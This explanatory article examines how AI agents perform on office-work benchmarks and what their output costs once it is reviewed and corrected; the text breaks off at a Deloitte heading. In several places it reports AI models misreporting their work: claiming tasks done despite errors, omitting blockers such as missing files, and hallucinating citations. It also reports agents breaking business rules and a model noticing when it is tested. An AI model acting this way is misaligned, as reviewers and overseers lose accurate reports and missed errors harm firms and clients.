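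The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built at OpenAI agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with each other (71%). It did worse when judging strong OpenAI models. The grader was built on GPT-5, and models tend to favor their own output, so OpenAI doesn't treat it as a full substitute for human graders. Artificial Analysis uses a different grading system, but it also raises the question of whose taste the grades reflect.

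Newer models don't always rate higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less checking and repair. But when Model ML tested both models on investment banking slides, Astra scored higher on following instructions, 69 to 62, and finished in two-thirds of the time. A firm that makes one kind of deck would learn more from trying both models on its own past decks than from either ranking.

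### Whether polished layout wins graders over

One objection to these results is that experts reward files that look good, which AI is very good at making. If so, a high win rate would be weak evidence that the numbers are right.

Appearance clearly matters to graders. In 2025 Claude stood out for document formatting and slide layout, while Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, including following instructions and doing calculations. Claude's rate of wins and ties was still almost nine percentage points higher. The failures in the table above explain only about three of those points, and style may explain much of the rest. One judge of GPT-5.2's work praised the surprisingly good layout of two deliverables but noted that one still contained minor errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that raters in a separate test preferred the new model's presentations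 to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time, and attributes this to their looks, visual variety and use of images.

Appearance probably isn't the whole explanation. The graders knew the occupation, had the source files, spent over an hour on each comparison and had to justify their choices. Models lost more comparisons because of missing content than because of bad formatting. Gemini and Grok did poorly mainly because they left things out, and a grader who checks for a file will notice it is missing even if the pages look good.

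A wrong number is easier to miss, because checking every figure in a cost workbook can take nearly as long as building it, and a grader with an hour for two workbooks will check only some of the figures. OpenAI had experts look again at the files that lost but reports no similar check of the files that won, where a mistake hidden by good presentation would most likely be.

Tests that ignore appearance give lower scores. Surge AI's GDP.pdf tests how well models reason over long professional documents, using a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in only 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a model can produce work that experts would often prefer while still getting something wrong in most attempts. It doesn't contradict GDPval's win rates, because the tasks are different and a professional might miss a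 criterion too.

The objection is therefore partly right. Layout is part of the quality of a customer presentation, but in the analyst's cost deck it matters much less than the totals. Good formatting also used to be a rough sign of care, since a colleague who had aligned every column had probably checked the sums as well. An agent can align the columns without checking anything, so a manager who judges a deck by its formatting will trust it too much.

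### What a clear brief leaves out

GDPval excludes tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which workers gain from experience but have never written down. It also excludes tasks that involve personal data, firms' own software or communication with other people. This leaves out much of the analyst's week, including meetings and the hours spent chasing colleagues for figures.

The requests are also clearer than many that reach an office worker. Graders considered 89% of them well specified, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened them. Part of an analyst's job is to work out that a request for "something on March costs" means a comparison with budget, by plant, for a manager who already knows about the freight problem.

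GDPval compares AI's work with that of unusually experienced professionals. A manufacturer considering AI for its monthly deck would compare it with an analyst who may have three years in the job, so GDPval may understate how well AI compares with the person it would replace. But that analyst knows the plant and its managers, and a GDPval professional working from the same reference files as the AI wouldn't.

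GDPval also grades a single submission, but the analyst's deck changes several times before the meeting. Each change has to carry through to the chart, the summary slide and the speaker notes without altering anything else. An agent that rebuilds the whole deck to correct one figure may also reword a slide that the finance director approved on Tuesday, so someone has to read all eight slides again.

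## Office work with scattered files and unclear instructions

Someone has to write a clear brief before an agent can follow it. The person who wrote the brief for the March cost deck had to find the current ledger among several copies and decide which of two freight figures to believe. An agent can be excellent at making slides but poor at this earlier work, so a firm that wants to replace the analyst needs software that can do both.

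Operating office programs is no longer much of an obstacle for AI. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway.

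### What an unclear request demands

Suppose the plant manager writes, "Can you pull something together on March costs before Thursday?" and gives no other details. The project folder holds three exports of the ledger. The carrier has emailed about a credit, and finance and the plant disagree in a chat thread about which month the credit belongs to.

An agent usually can't read all of a company's files, so it lists folders, searches for words such as "freight" and opens what seems relevant. That search will miss a chat message about freight that reads "they fixed it, use the new number". When two files disagree, the agent also needs a reason to prefer one. The newest file isn't always the right one, because it may be a copy in which someone was trying out a different budget.

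AI models can fail at office work by settling early on a wrong source or interpretation and sticking with it. This happened in 57% of the failed attempts that Artificial Analysis classified for *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), which had 26 models answer each of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents five times. A bad assumption is probably hard to drop because each step builds on the ones before it.

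The best model in that August test, Claude Opus 5, answered 54% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 81% correctly at least once but only 41% on all five. A manager who receives a single answer can't tell from it whether the model gets that question right consistently or only some of the time.

A request can also be clear but fail to ask about something the person needs to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this with 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files. In one, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that either date would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention, as a good tax adviser would have, that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

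OpenAI's GDPval study (Patwardhan et al.) tested vaguer instructions by cutting requests to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and the right files still came attached to each request, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents perform when they must also find the files.

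### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, tests AI models on office work that combines scattered files with unclear instructions. It has four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A single task can draw on hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other. The deliverables include financial models and board presentations. Artificial Analysis keeps all 91 tasks private, so developers can't train their models on them.

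AI models grade each deliverable against a rubric, which is a list of pass-or-fail checks, and compare it with another model's version for quality of analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the rubric, analysis and presentation results into one Elo rating.

A public sample project, which doesn't count toward the scores, is an investigation of New Zealand's egg market before a business deal. For one check, *AA Briefcase Lite* lists at least seven source files, including four information sheets on hen housing, a Slack export and a summary of supermarkets' pledges. The market overview passes this check only if it uses the regulatory name for each kind of housing, such as "free-range" where a marketer might write "pasture-raised".

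At launch, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. Models that passed at least 30% of checks overall passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

Scattered files therefore lowered the stronger models' scores by about 15 percentage points. Those models lost more on checks that needed only the instructions, failing 45% of them. In Artificial Analysis' breakdown of failures, too, stronger models more often missed requirements, some hidden in the files and others stated in the task, while weaker models overlooked files, submitted unusable work or submitted nothing. Better file search would fix only some of these failures.

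The 3% figure needs careful interpretation because passing every check is a strict standard. An agent that passed each of 20 independent checks 90% of the time would pass all 20 in about 12% of tasks. The launch results also don't include a human professional's score for comparison.

The grading could also be too lenient about citations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the AI that applies the rubric sees the submission but not the project's files, and is instructed to accept a citation that is specific and well formed. An invented source could pass unless one of the rubric's checks names the correct fact.

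### Newer models on AA-Briefcase

Newer models have much higher ratings, but the ratings are easy to misread because Artificial Analysis recalculates them as it adds models. In autumn 2026 it also moved to version 1.1, which kept the same tasks but changed the formula. Claude Opus 5's rating has fallen twice, although the model has not changed.

| Ranking | Rating of Claude Opus 5 | Highest-rated model |
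|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 1720 | Claude Opus 5, 1720 |
| September 2026 | 1685 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1694 |
| December 2026 (v1.1) | 1653 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1811 |

The July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September ones from Artificial Analysis (2026). The current ranking puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 158 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, whereas comparing July's 1720 with December's 1811 would give a gain of only 91 points. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 follows Sonnet 5.5 with 1796, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1781.

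These ratings don't convert into a share of checks passed. That share must have risen since June, because Artificial Analysis credits Opus 5's lead in July mainly to better analysis and more checks passed. GPT-6 Astra improved on both again in September. Cheap models remain far behind. In Artificial Analysis' *How Thinking Machines Lab’s Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026), four of them passed between 15% and 21% of the checks. The ratings also don't show how often the current leaders complete a whole task without a miss, which is the figure a firm would most want.

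Artificial Analysis also publishes pass rates by file type, including PowerPoint, but normalizes them across the models it tested, so a firm can use them to choose between models but not to tell whether any model makes good enough decks. Presentation has improved less steadily than analysis. GPT-6 Astra's presentation rating was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which still led all models in September. In the launch results, the models that inspected their own pages most made the best-looking files. Claude Fable 5 inspected its pages 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview almost never did.

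### Tests of work inside business software

In APEX-Agents, the test for which Vidgen and colleagues surveyed professionals about their week, the agent must also find what it needs among a project's files and messages. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the test's 480 tasks. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) lists 33 simulated projects in the test, with tasks such as reviewing a contract, valuing a company in a spreadsheet and reconciling survey results. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every grading criterion. In January 2026 Vidgen and colleagues reported a best score of 24.0%, from Gemini 3 Flash.

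Alibaba's Qwen4 Max now has the best score, 59.1%, on Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*. This version uses 452 tasks and its own setup, so some of the gain may not be real progress. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was already available in July, is in second place, so Artificial Analysis probably hasn't run the newest Claude and GPT models, the best of which might beat Qwen4 Max. Other researchers have moved on to a revised test, APEX-Agents 1.1, whose scores are a separate series. *AutoSwarm* (2026) uses this revised test.

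Many office tasks involve updating a record rather than producing a file. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests such work with tasks based on common patterns at Zapier, whose software connects business programs. An agent might have to read an emailed request, look up a customer, follow a policy document, update the right entry, and tell the right person. Some of the records it finds are irrelevant or misleading.

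A program grades the agent's work by checking the final state of every system, and it also checks for damage. As an example of damage, Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an agent that emails everyone in the company to be sure of reaching the right people.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) covers 657 private tasks in 40 simulated programs. Each task is scored by the share of its objectives that the agent completed, but the score is zero if the agent broke a business rule. In July, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives, but broken rules reduced its score to 48.6%. Every model broke rules, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which broke them least often, still did so about once in every two tasks.

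GPT-6 Astra had reached 69% by September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Shepard and Salimans had put the best models below 10% in April, but they scored the test differently, so progress can only be fairly measured from July. The rise since then, twenty points in two months, is still fast.

In July, agents were weakest in finance, where they completed about a third of the objectives, compared with around 60% in support and operations. An analyst who prepares cost reports does work closer to finance than to customer support, so a firm shouldn't assume that an agent that handles support tickets well can also take over the budget.

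### Whole projects and whole workdays

Employers care more about finished jobs than single checks. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

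The jump is remarkable, but only some of the index's projects resemble office work. They include data analysis, but also game development, architecture and video animation, and an agent that can't animate a character may still write a good cost report. Freelance clients also have to explain the job to a stranger, so the index tests whether AI can finish a large project to a paying client's standard more than whether it can handle a vague request from a colleague.

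A model's rank on one test can also be a poor guide to its rank on another. Claude Fable 5.2 did nearly twice as well as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects, but Opus 5.5 rates slightly higher on AA-Briefcase.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on the rubric on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When one of Epoch's researchers had tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. A score of 65% is still some way from work that a colleague could use as it is.

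ORGWorld comes closest to an ordinary office day. Each of its 56 simulated workdays lasts nine hours and includes nine workplace systems, a company handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. New requests can arrive while the agent is working on a project that involves several departments. A day counts as a success only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden.

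Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 39 of 56 simulated workdays (69.6%), according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded on 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Human employees also miss tasks on busy days, so 69.6% may be less bad than it sounds. But a firm that bought one of the weaker models to save money would see it fail on more than four days in five.

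### What the tests still leave out

AA-Briefcase mostly leaves out meetings, the largest item in the analyst's week. Its agents can read meeting transcripts, but the rules don't let them ask anyone questions, such as whether "costs" includes overtime. They have to record their assumptions and carry on.

This makes the test harder than real use in one way, since a firm could easily let an agent send the plant manager a question. But the test is also easier because the agent already has access to every relevant file, whereas in a real firm the decisive spreadsheet may be on the laptop of a colleague who is on holiday. The task also gives the exact name of each file to submit.

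Office politics is even harder to simulate. Suppose the finance director and the plant manager each want a freight overrun to appear in the other's budget. Graders can use a rubric to check whether an analyst put the overrun in the right budget, but they can't easily check whether the analyst thought to show both of them the slide before the meeting, so that neither first heard about it in front of their boss.

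Simulated colleagues capture only part of what makes this work difficult. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares how tightly different tests control their simulated people, ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts that its designers wrote. Tight control keeps a test fair because each agent meets the same colleagues, but real colleagues forget, take offense, or give the figure they wish were true. *WorkWorlds* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier tests for simulating companies with no operating history and employees who all share the same perspective.

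Memory across months is mostly untested too. AA-Briefcase's projects run for weeks, but the agent does each task in a separate run and never sees its earlier work. Later tasks may instead come with standard versions of the earlier deliverables, so an agent that got the second week's forecast wrong doesn't have to build on its mistake in the third. The analyst does have to work from earlier mistakes, and also remembers in June that the plant's March figures needed correcting twice.

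Researchers are beginning to fill these gaps. In *OfficeTown* (2026), messages, files and decisions carry over and affect later assignments. *AutoBuddy* (2026) gives an agent one employee's mail, chat, calendar and files and asks it to work out what needs doing. This is part of office work, but nearly every other test skips it by assigning the tasks.

Some of the remaining difficulty comes from how firms keep records rather than from the models. An AI agent can find a decision about freight if somebody wrote it down where the agent can search, so a firm that records its meetings and logs its decisions will get better work from the same software. The agent will still lack information that people prefer not to write down, such as a finance director's real opinion of a plant's forecasts.

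## What a usable piece of AI work costs once it is checked

An agent can make the March cost deck for a few dollars or less, but that is often the smallest part of the total cost. Somebody has to check the deck before the plant manager can rely on it, and if it fails the check, the firm also pays an analyst to redo it.

### One attempt and one check

Patwardhan and colleagues added up these costs for GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI deliverables with those of experienced professionals. In the simplest arrangement, a professional has the model attempt a task once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The firm pays for the model and the check every time, but for the handmade version only when the AI's version fails:

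expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's cost per attempt, R is the cost of the reviewer's time, and H is the cost of having a person do the task. The win rate, w, is a proxy for the chance that the reviewer accepts the AI's version.

On the 220 public tasks, professionals needed 404 minutes on average, which makes H $361 at the median wages of their occupations. R was $86, for the 109 minutes that graders spent on average when they first judged a task. GPT-5, a 2025 model, cost 474 times less than the professionals, which puts M at about $0.76. Its win rate was 39%, so the expected cost was:

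$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

Once somebody checks the files and redoes the failures, AI is only 1.18 times cheaper than the professional, rather than 474 times. GPT-5 finished a task in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than a professional, but with review and rework the whole process was only 1.12 times faster.

The 39% probably includes ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of AI deliverables that graders rated better than the professional's, but OpenAI later reported 38.8% for GPT-5's wins and ties combined.

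### When an attempt pays for itself

Trying AI first saves money if the expected cost is lower than H:

M + R + (1 − w) × H < H

Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives the lowest win rate at which the attempt pays:

w > (M + R) ÷ H

With GPT-5's figures, that is $86.76 ÷ $361, or about 0.24. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time. It cost about seven cents per task, but a firm that tried it first would have spent about $402 per task, 11% more than without AI.

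Because M is so small in these examples, the threshold is close to R ÷ H, the cost of checking a piece of work as a share of the cost of making it. That share varies a lot between tasks. If the analyst needs two and a half hours to make a deck from agreed figures and twenty minutes to check one, the AI's version has to pass only about one time in seven. For a cost workbook in which the reviewer has to trace every figure to an invoice, checking might take four-fifths as long as building, so the AI's version would have to pass more than 80% of the time.

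By this formula, even if every AI deliverable passed, the firm would still pay $87 per task, almost all of it for review. The professional would cost about 4.2 times as much. The firm could save more only by spending less on checking.

Some of the formula's assumptions make AI look more expensive than it is. A reviewer who finds a missing chart, for example, will usually add it instead of starting again. If the average failure took half of H to repair, the professional would cost 1.8 times as much as GPT-5, instead of 1.18 times.

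The result also depends on what the reviewer will accept. GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons with professionals' work, but only about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use. If a firm insists on work as good as an experienced professional's, the ratio is 1.18. If it accepts anything usable, w rises to about 0.82, and the same deliverables at the same prices are about 2.4 times cheaper than handmade ones.

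A firm could also let the model try again after a failure. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would take 1 ÷ w attempts on average to get one that passed, and a firm that kept trying until then would pay (M + R) ÷ w per task. Patwardhan and colleagues put GPT-5's advantage at 1.63 times on this basis. They consider this estimate too pessimistic, because a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at checking.

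Failures tend to repeat. In Artificial Analysis' test of questions about spreadsheets and documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed all five attempts at 19% of the questions. When a model fails because it misreads a template, a second attempt with the same instructions will often fail too, and the firm pays for another review.

Median wages probably understate what experienced professionals cost, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. This hardly changes the comparison, because higher wages raise H and R together. Averaging across tasks may affect it more. Half of the public tasks are worth less than about $175, and an $86 review of a $175 task would raise the threshold to about 0.5. But shorter tasks should take less time to check, so the real threshold is probably lower.

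### What the software costs per task

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and text the model reads costs less per token than text it writes. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Agents read a lot because each step sends the model the record of the task so far. On AA-Briefcase, the test with simulated projects and thousands of scattered files, Opus 5 took an average of 103 steps per task at its highest effort setting. Anthropic takes 90% off the price of text the model has recently read, but the cost still accumulates over that many steps.

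GPT-5's 76 cents is therefore a poor guide to the price of a long task. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase in June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, cost more than $31 per task. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about four cents, but none of the cheapest models came close to the leaders in quality. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was rated about 90 points below Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less than a quarter as much.

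Prices also change quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 at $22.30 per task and Claude Opus 5, the new leader, at $17.79. At a lower effort setting, Opus 5 still rated above Fable 5 and cost $10.41.

At $31 per task, the break-even win rate rises from 0.24 to ($31 + $86) ÷ $361, or 0.32. The table below shows how the savings change with M and w. It uses GDPval's costs for people and the $31 from AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are different, so the results are only illustrative. A win rate of 0.8 is slightly below what OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on GDPval this spring.

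| Case | M | w | Expected cost per task | Compared with a $361 professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, nobody checks | $0.76 | | $0.76 | 474 times cheaper |
| GPT-4o | $0.07 | 0.125 | $402 | 11% more expensive |
| GPT-5 | $0.76 | 0.39 | $307 | 1.18 times cheaper |
| GPT-5's win rate at $31 a task | $31 | 0.39 | $337 | 1.07 times cheaper |
| Higher win rate at GPT-5's price | $0.76 | 0.80 | $159 | 2.3 times cheaper |
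| Higher win rate at $31 a task | $31 | 0.80 | $189 | 1.9 times cheaper |
| Every deliverable passes | $0.76 | 1.00 | $87 | 4.2 times cheaper |

On a task this size, each percentage point of the win rate w is worth 1% of H, or $3.61, so a model that costs $30 more is the better buy if it raises the win rate by more than about eight points. On small tasks, the price of the software matters more. If an analyst who costs $60 an hour can answer a question in ten minutes, the answer costs $10, and an agent that costs $10 to run saves nothing even if nobody checks its answer.

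### Errors that get past the reviewer

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognizes bad work. Patwardhan and colleagues say that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very large in some fields. A simple way to extend their formula is to add the expected loss from serious errors that the reviewer misses:

expected loss per task = error rate × share missed × cost of one missed error

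Suppose 2% of AI deliverables contain a serious error, roughly the share of GPT-5's files that graders judged catastrophic. If reviewers miss half of these errors and each one costs the firm $20,000, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $200 per task. At a win rate of 0.8, the firm was saving $202 per task, so the missed errors would cancel nearly all of that saving. The 50% miss rate and the $20,000 are assumptions, and the expected loss changes in proportion to each. If a missed error cost $1,000, the expected loss would be only $10. Courts and customers have already made some firms pay for serious errors in AI work.

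People make serious mistakes too. If a professional's files contain such an error 1% of the time and nobody checks them, they also cost the firm $200 per task, and AI keeps its full advantage. A fair comparison therefore has to include the errors and the review on both sides:

cost with a person = H + review of the person's work + the person's error rate × share missed × cost of one missed error

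Patwardhan and colleagues note that human work is commonly reviewed too, but they left that review out of their calculation. If a supervisor would spend the same $86 checking a professional's file, that file costs $361 + $86, or $447. The break-even win rate then falls from 0.24 to $86.76 ÷ $447, or 0.19.

Supervisors probably spend less time checking a colleague's work than an agent's, because they have learned over several years which of the colleague's figures need a second look. They can learn something similar about an agent, but may have to start again when its developer replaces the model.

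### Legal work that is almost right

The formula treats a deliverable as either good or bad, but much AI work is now mostly right with a few things wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* measures this with 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. In one published example of such work, an agent reads the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy and reports which ones the other side could end or change if ownership changes.

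Three AI judges grade each deliverable against a list of criteria. Another check compares it with the source documents to find hallucinations. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers prefer. A hallucination counts as material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

A task's score is the share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion, but one material hallucination reduces it to zero. The table shows five models at their highest effort settings.

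| Model | Criteria passed | Whole-task score | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 8.6% | 0.03 | $13.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Astra for Law, the best of them, passed 94.4% of the criteria but scored 20.8% on whole tasks. As on AA-Briefcase, a small chance of missing each criterion adds up over a long list.

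Muse Spark passed more criteria than any other model in the table, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task. A reviewer who checked only whether the report covered every required topic would have rated it first. Price is a poor guide to quality here, since Claude Fable 5.2 cost more than five times as much as Astra for Law and scored about a third as high. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came two months after GPT-6 Astra, scored higher for less than half the cost.

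If a firm threw away any report with a fault, w would be 0.208. With GDPval's costs for people and Astra for Law's $7.33, the expected cost would be about $379, slightly more than having a professional do all the work. A sensible firm would instead have a lawyer add the missing clause, and if each repair cost a tenth of H, the total would fall to about $122.

That repair is cheap only if the lawyer finds the fault. A report with one missing clause looks much like a complete one, so the lawyer may have to go back to the contracts to notice. The leaderboard compares only AI models, so it doesn't show how often a lawyer working alone would meet every criterion.

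### How many errors reviewers catch

Even people who are looking for errors miss many of them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 information systems students to find eight errors he had planted in a spreadsheet. Working alone, they caught 63%. When they checked it again in groups of three, they caught 83%, but three people's time costs three times as much. Professionals might do better, though they usually have other work waiting and nobody has told them how many errors to look for. The assumption above that reviewers miss half of the errors is therefore plausible.

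Seeing an AI's wrong answer first can also sway a reviewer toward it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. In one task, a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed, but the right conclusion depended on details in interview notes. Consultants who used GPT-4 had the same notes and were free to disagree with the model, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without AI. Newer models would probably solve that case, but they still miss details in scattered files.

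Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers got about 20% right and the very experienced ones a little under half. Reading X-rays differs from checking a budget, but the result suggests that a firm that has its most junior staff review AI work saves on wages but lets more errors through.

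Fluent writing and neat formatting make AI work harder to check. A colleague who doesn't understand why freight costs rose often writes a vague explanation, so the reviewer knows where to ask questions. A language model can write a clear explanation whether it is right or invented.

People also tend to check less when they trust the tool. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which people adopted AI output with little scrutiny while becoming more confident in themselves. Knowledge workers who were more confident in AI put less effort into critical thinking.

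Kewenig and colleagues' own experiment shows that a feeling of ease can be misleading. In it, 297 knowledge workers wrote two briefs with AI. For the first brief, one group used an interface that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs, and there was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later, but they rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding. Although the experiment didn't test whether people catch errors, it suggests that a firm shouldn't judge its review process by how easy reviewers find it.

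AI can also produce work faster than people can check it. GPT-5 needed four and a half minutes for a GDPval task and graders needed 109, so one agent running continuously would keep about 24 reviewers busy. A firm that wants the savings from all that output will be tempted to give each reviewer more files and less time per file.

Errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a target object in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff screen bags. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone who has just approved forty correct cost reports is in a similar position when checking the next one.

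Better AI can lead to worse checking. Dell'Acqua (2022) tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who assessed 44 résumés with the help of AI. Recruiters with the more accurate AI assessed the résumés less accurately than those with a weaker one, because they put in less effort and followed its advice more readily.

Part of the gain from a better model can disappear in this way. If serious errors fell from 2% of deliverables to 1%, but reviewers went from missing half of them to missing nine in ten, the expected loss in the earlier example would fall only from $200 to $180 per task. The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption, and a large enough improvement in the model would outweigh any decline in reviewers' attention. But to work out how much a new model reduces its expected losses, a firm needs to know the share of errors its reviewers miss as well as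 the model's error rate.

### When the AI leaves out what went wrong

Reviewers usually start with the note that comes with a file. For example, if an AI agent reports that it couldn't open a carrier's invoices and used February's freight figure instead, the analyst reviewing the file can go straight to that number. Without that information, the analyst has to suspect every number equally or trust them all.

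The newest models are not reliably better at this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two November 2026 models did worse than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two tests of whether a model mentions obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the two models, covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

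OpenAI says instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A firm that uses the models through its own software would need to add similar instructions and test whether they work.

It is also uncertain how well such tests predict ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. If a model reports problems more fully in a test than in daily use, a firm would underestimate how many its reviewers have to find themselves.

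A firm can rely less on the agent's own account of its work if the program that runs the agent lists the files that failed to open and the searches that found nothing, then attaches that list to the deliverable. The reviewer would then know about the missing invoices even if the agent's note didn't mention them. The list can't show that the agent misread a file it opened.

A firm could also ask the model how sure it is. OpenAI's longer prompt for GPT-5 on GDPval told the model to mention any part of the task it couldn't complete and to end with its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the submission was correct. If those numbers were accurate, reviewers could spend most of their time on the files with low scores. The firm would first have to compare the numbers with what its own reviewers find, because a model that doesn't mention a missing file may also be too confident about the result.

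### Paying for less checking

As with email, a full review is worth its price only when the errors it catches would cost more. If 2% of files contain a serious error and the reviewer catches half of those errors, reviewing a hundred files prevents one. At $86 per review, that is $8,600 for each error caught. If a serious error would cost less than that, a firm could reasonably choose a shorter check, though this would also let through more work that is weak but not seriously wrong.

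Software can do part of the checking. An ordinary program can compare every total in the deck with the ledger in seconds, and it is as accurate on the fortieth deck as on the first. A second AI model can look for claims that the source files don't support, as Artificial Analysis does for legal work, though it may make the same mistake as the first model. If these checks cut the reviewer's time from 109 minutes to 30 without letting more errors through, AI with a win rate of 0.8 would be about 3.7 times cheaper than a professional instead of 2.3.

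The monthly cost deck shows how these costs combine. An analyst at $60 an hour takes two and a half hours to make it, which costs $150. If an agent makes it for $10, a twenty-minute check costs $20, and redoing one deck in five by hand adds an average of $30 per deck, the total is $60, a saving of $90. If 2% of the agent's decks also contain a serious error, the check misses half of those errors, and each missed error costs the firm $5,000 in bad decisions, the average cost per deck rises by another $50 and the saving falls to $40.

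If the firm sent the same deck to a bank to support a loan application, and a wrong total could cost it $50,000, the expected loss from missed errors would be $500 per deck. The firm should then have the analyst make the deck, unless the analyst's own errors get through nearly as often as the agent's.

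## Who pays when AI-produced work is wrong

The last section assumed that a firm bears the whole cost of any error it makes and fails to catch. In practice, part of that cost can fall on a client, a customer, an insurer or the company that supplied the AI. How much checking the firm has reason to pay for depends on its share of the cost.

When an error stays inside the firm, the firm bears the loss. If a wrong total in the cost deck leads the plant manager to drop a good carrier, the manufacturer pays for it, as it would if the analyst had made the mistake. Errors in reports, chat messages and court filings reach outsiders, who may have a contract or a legal right to compensation.

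### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

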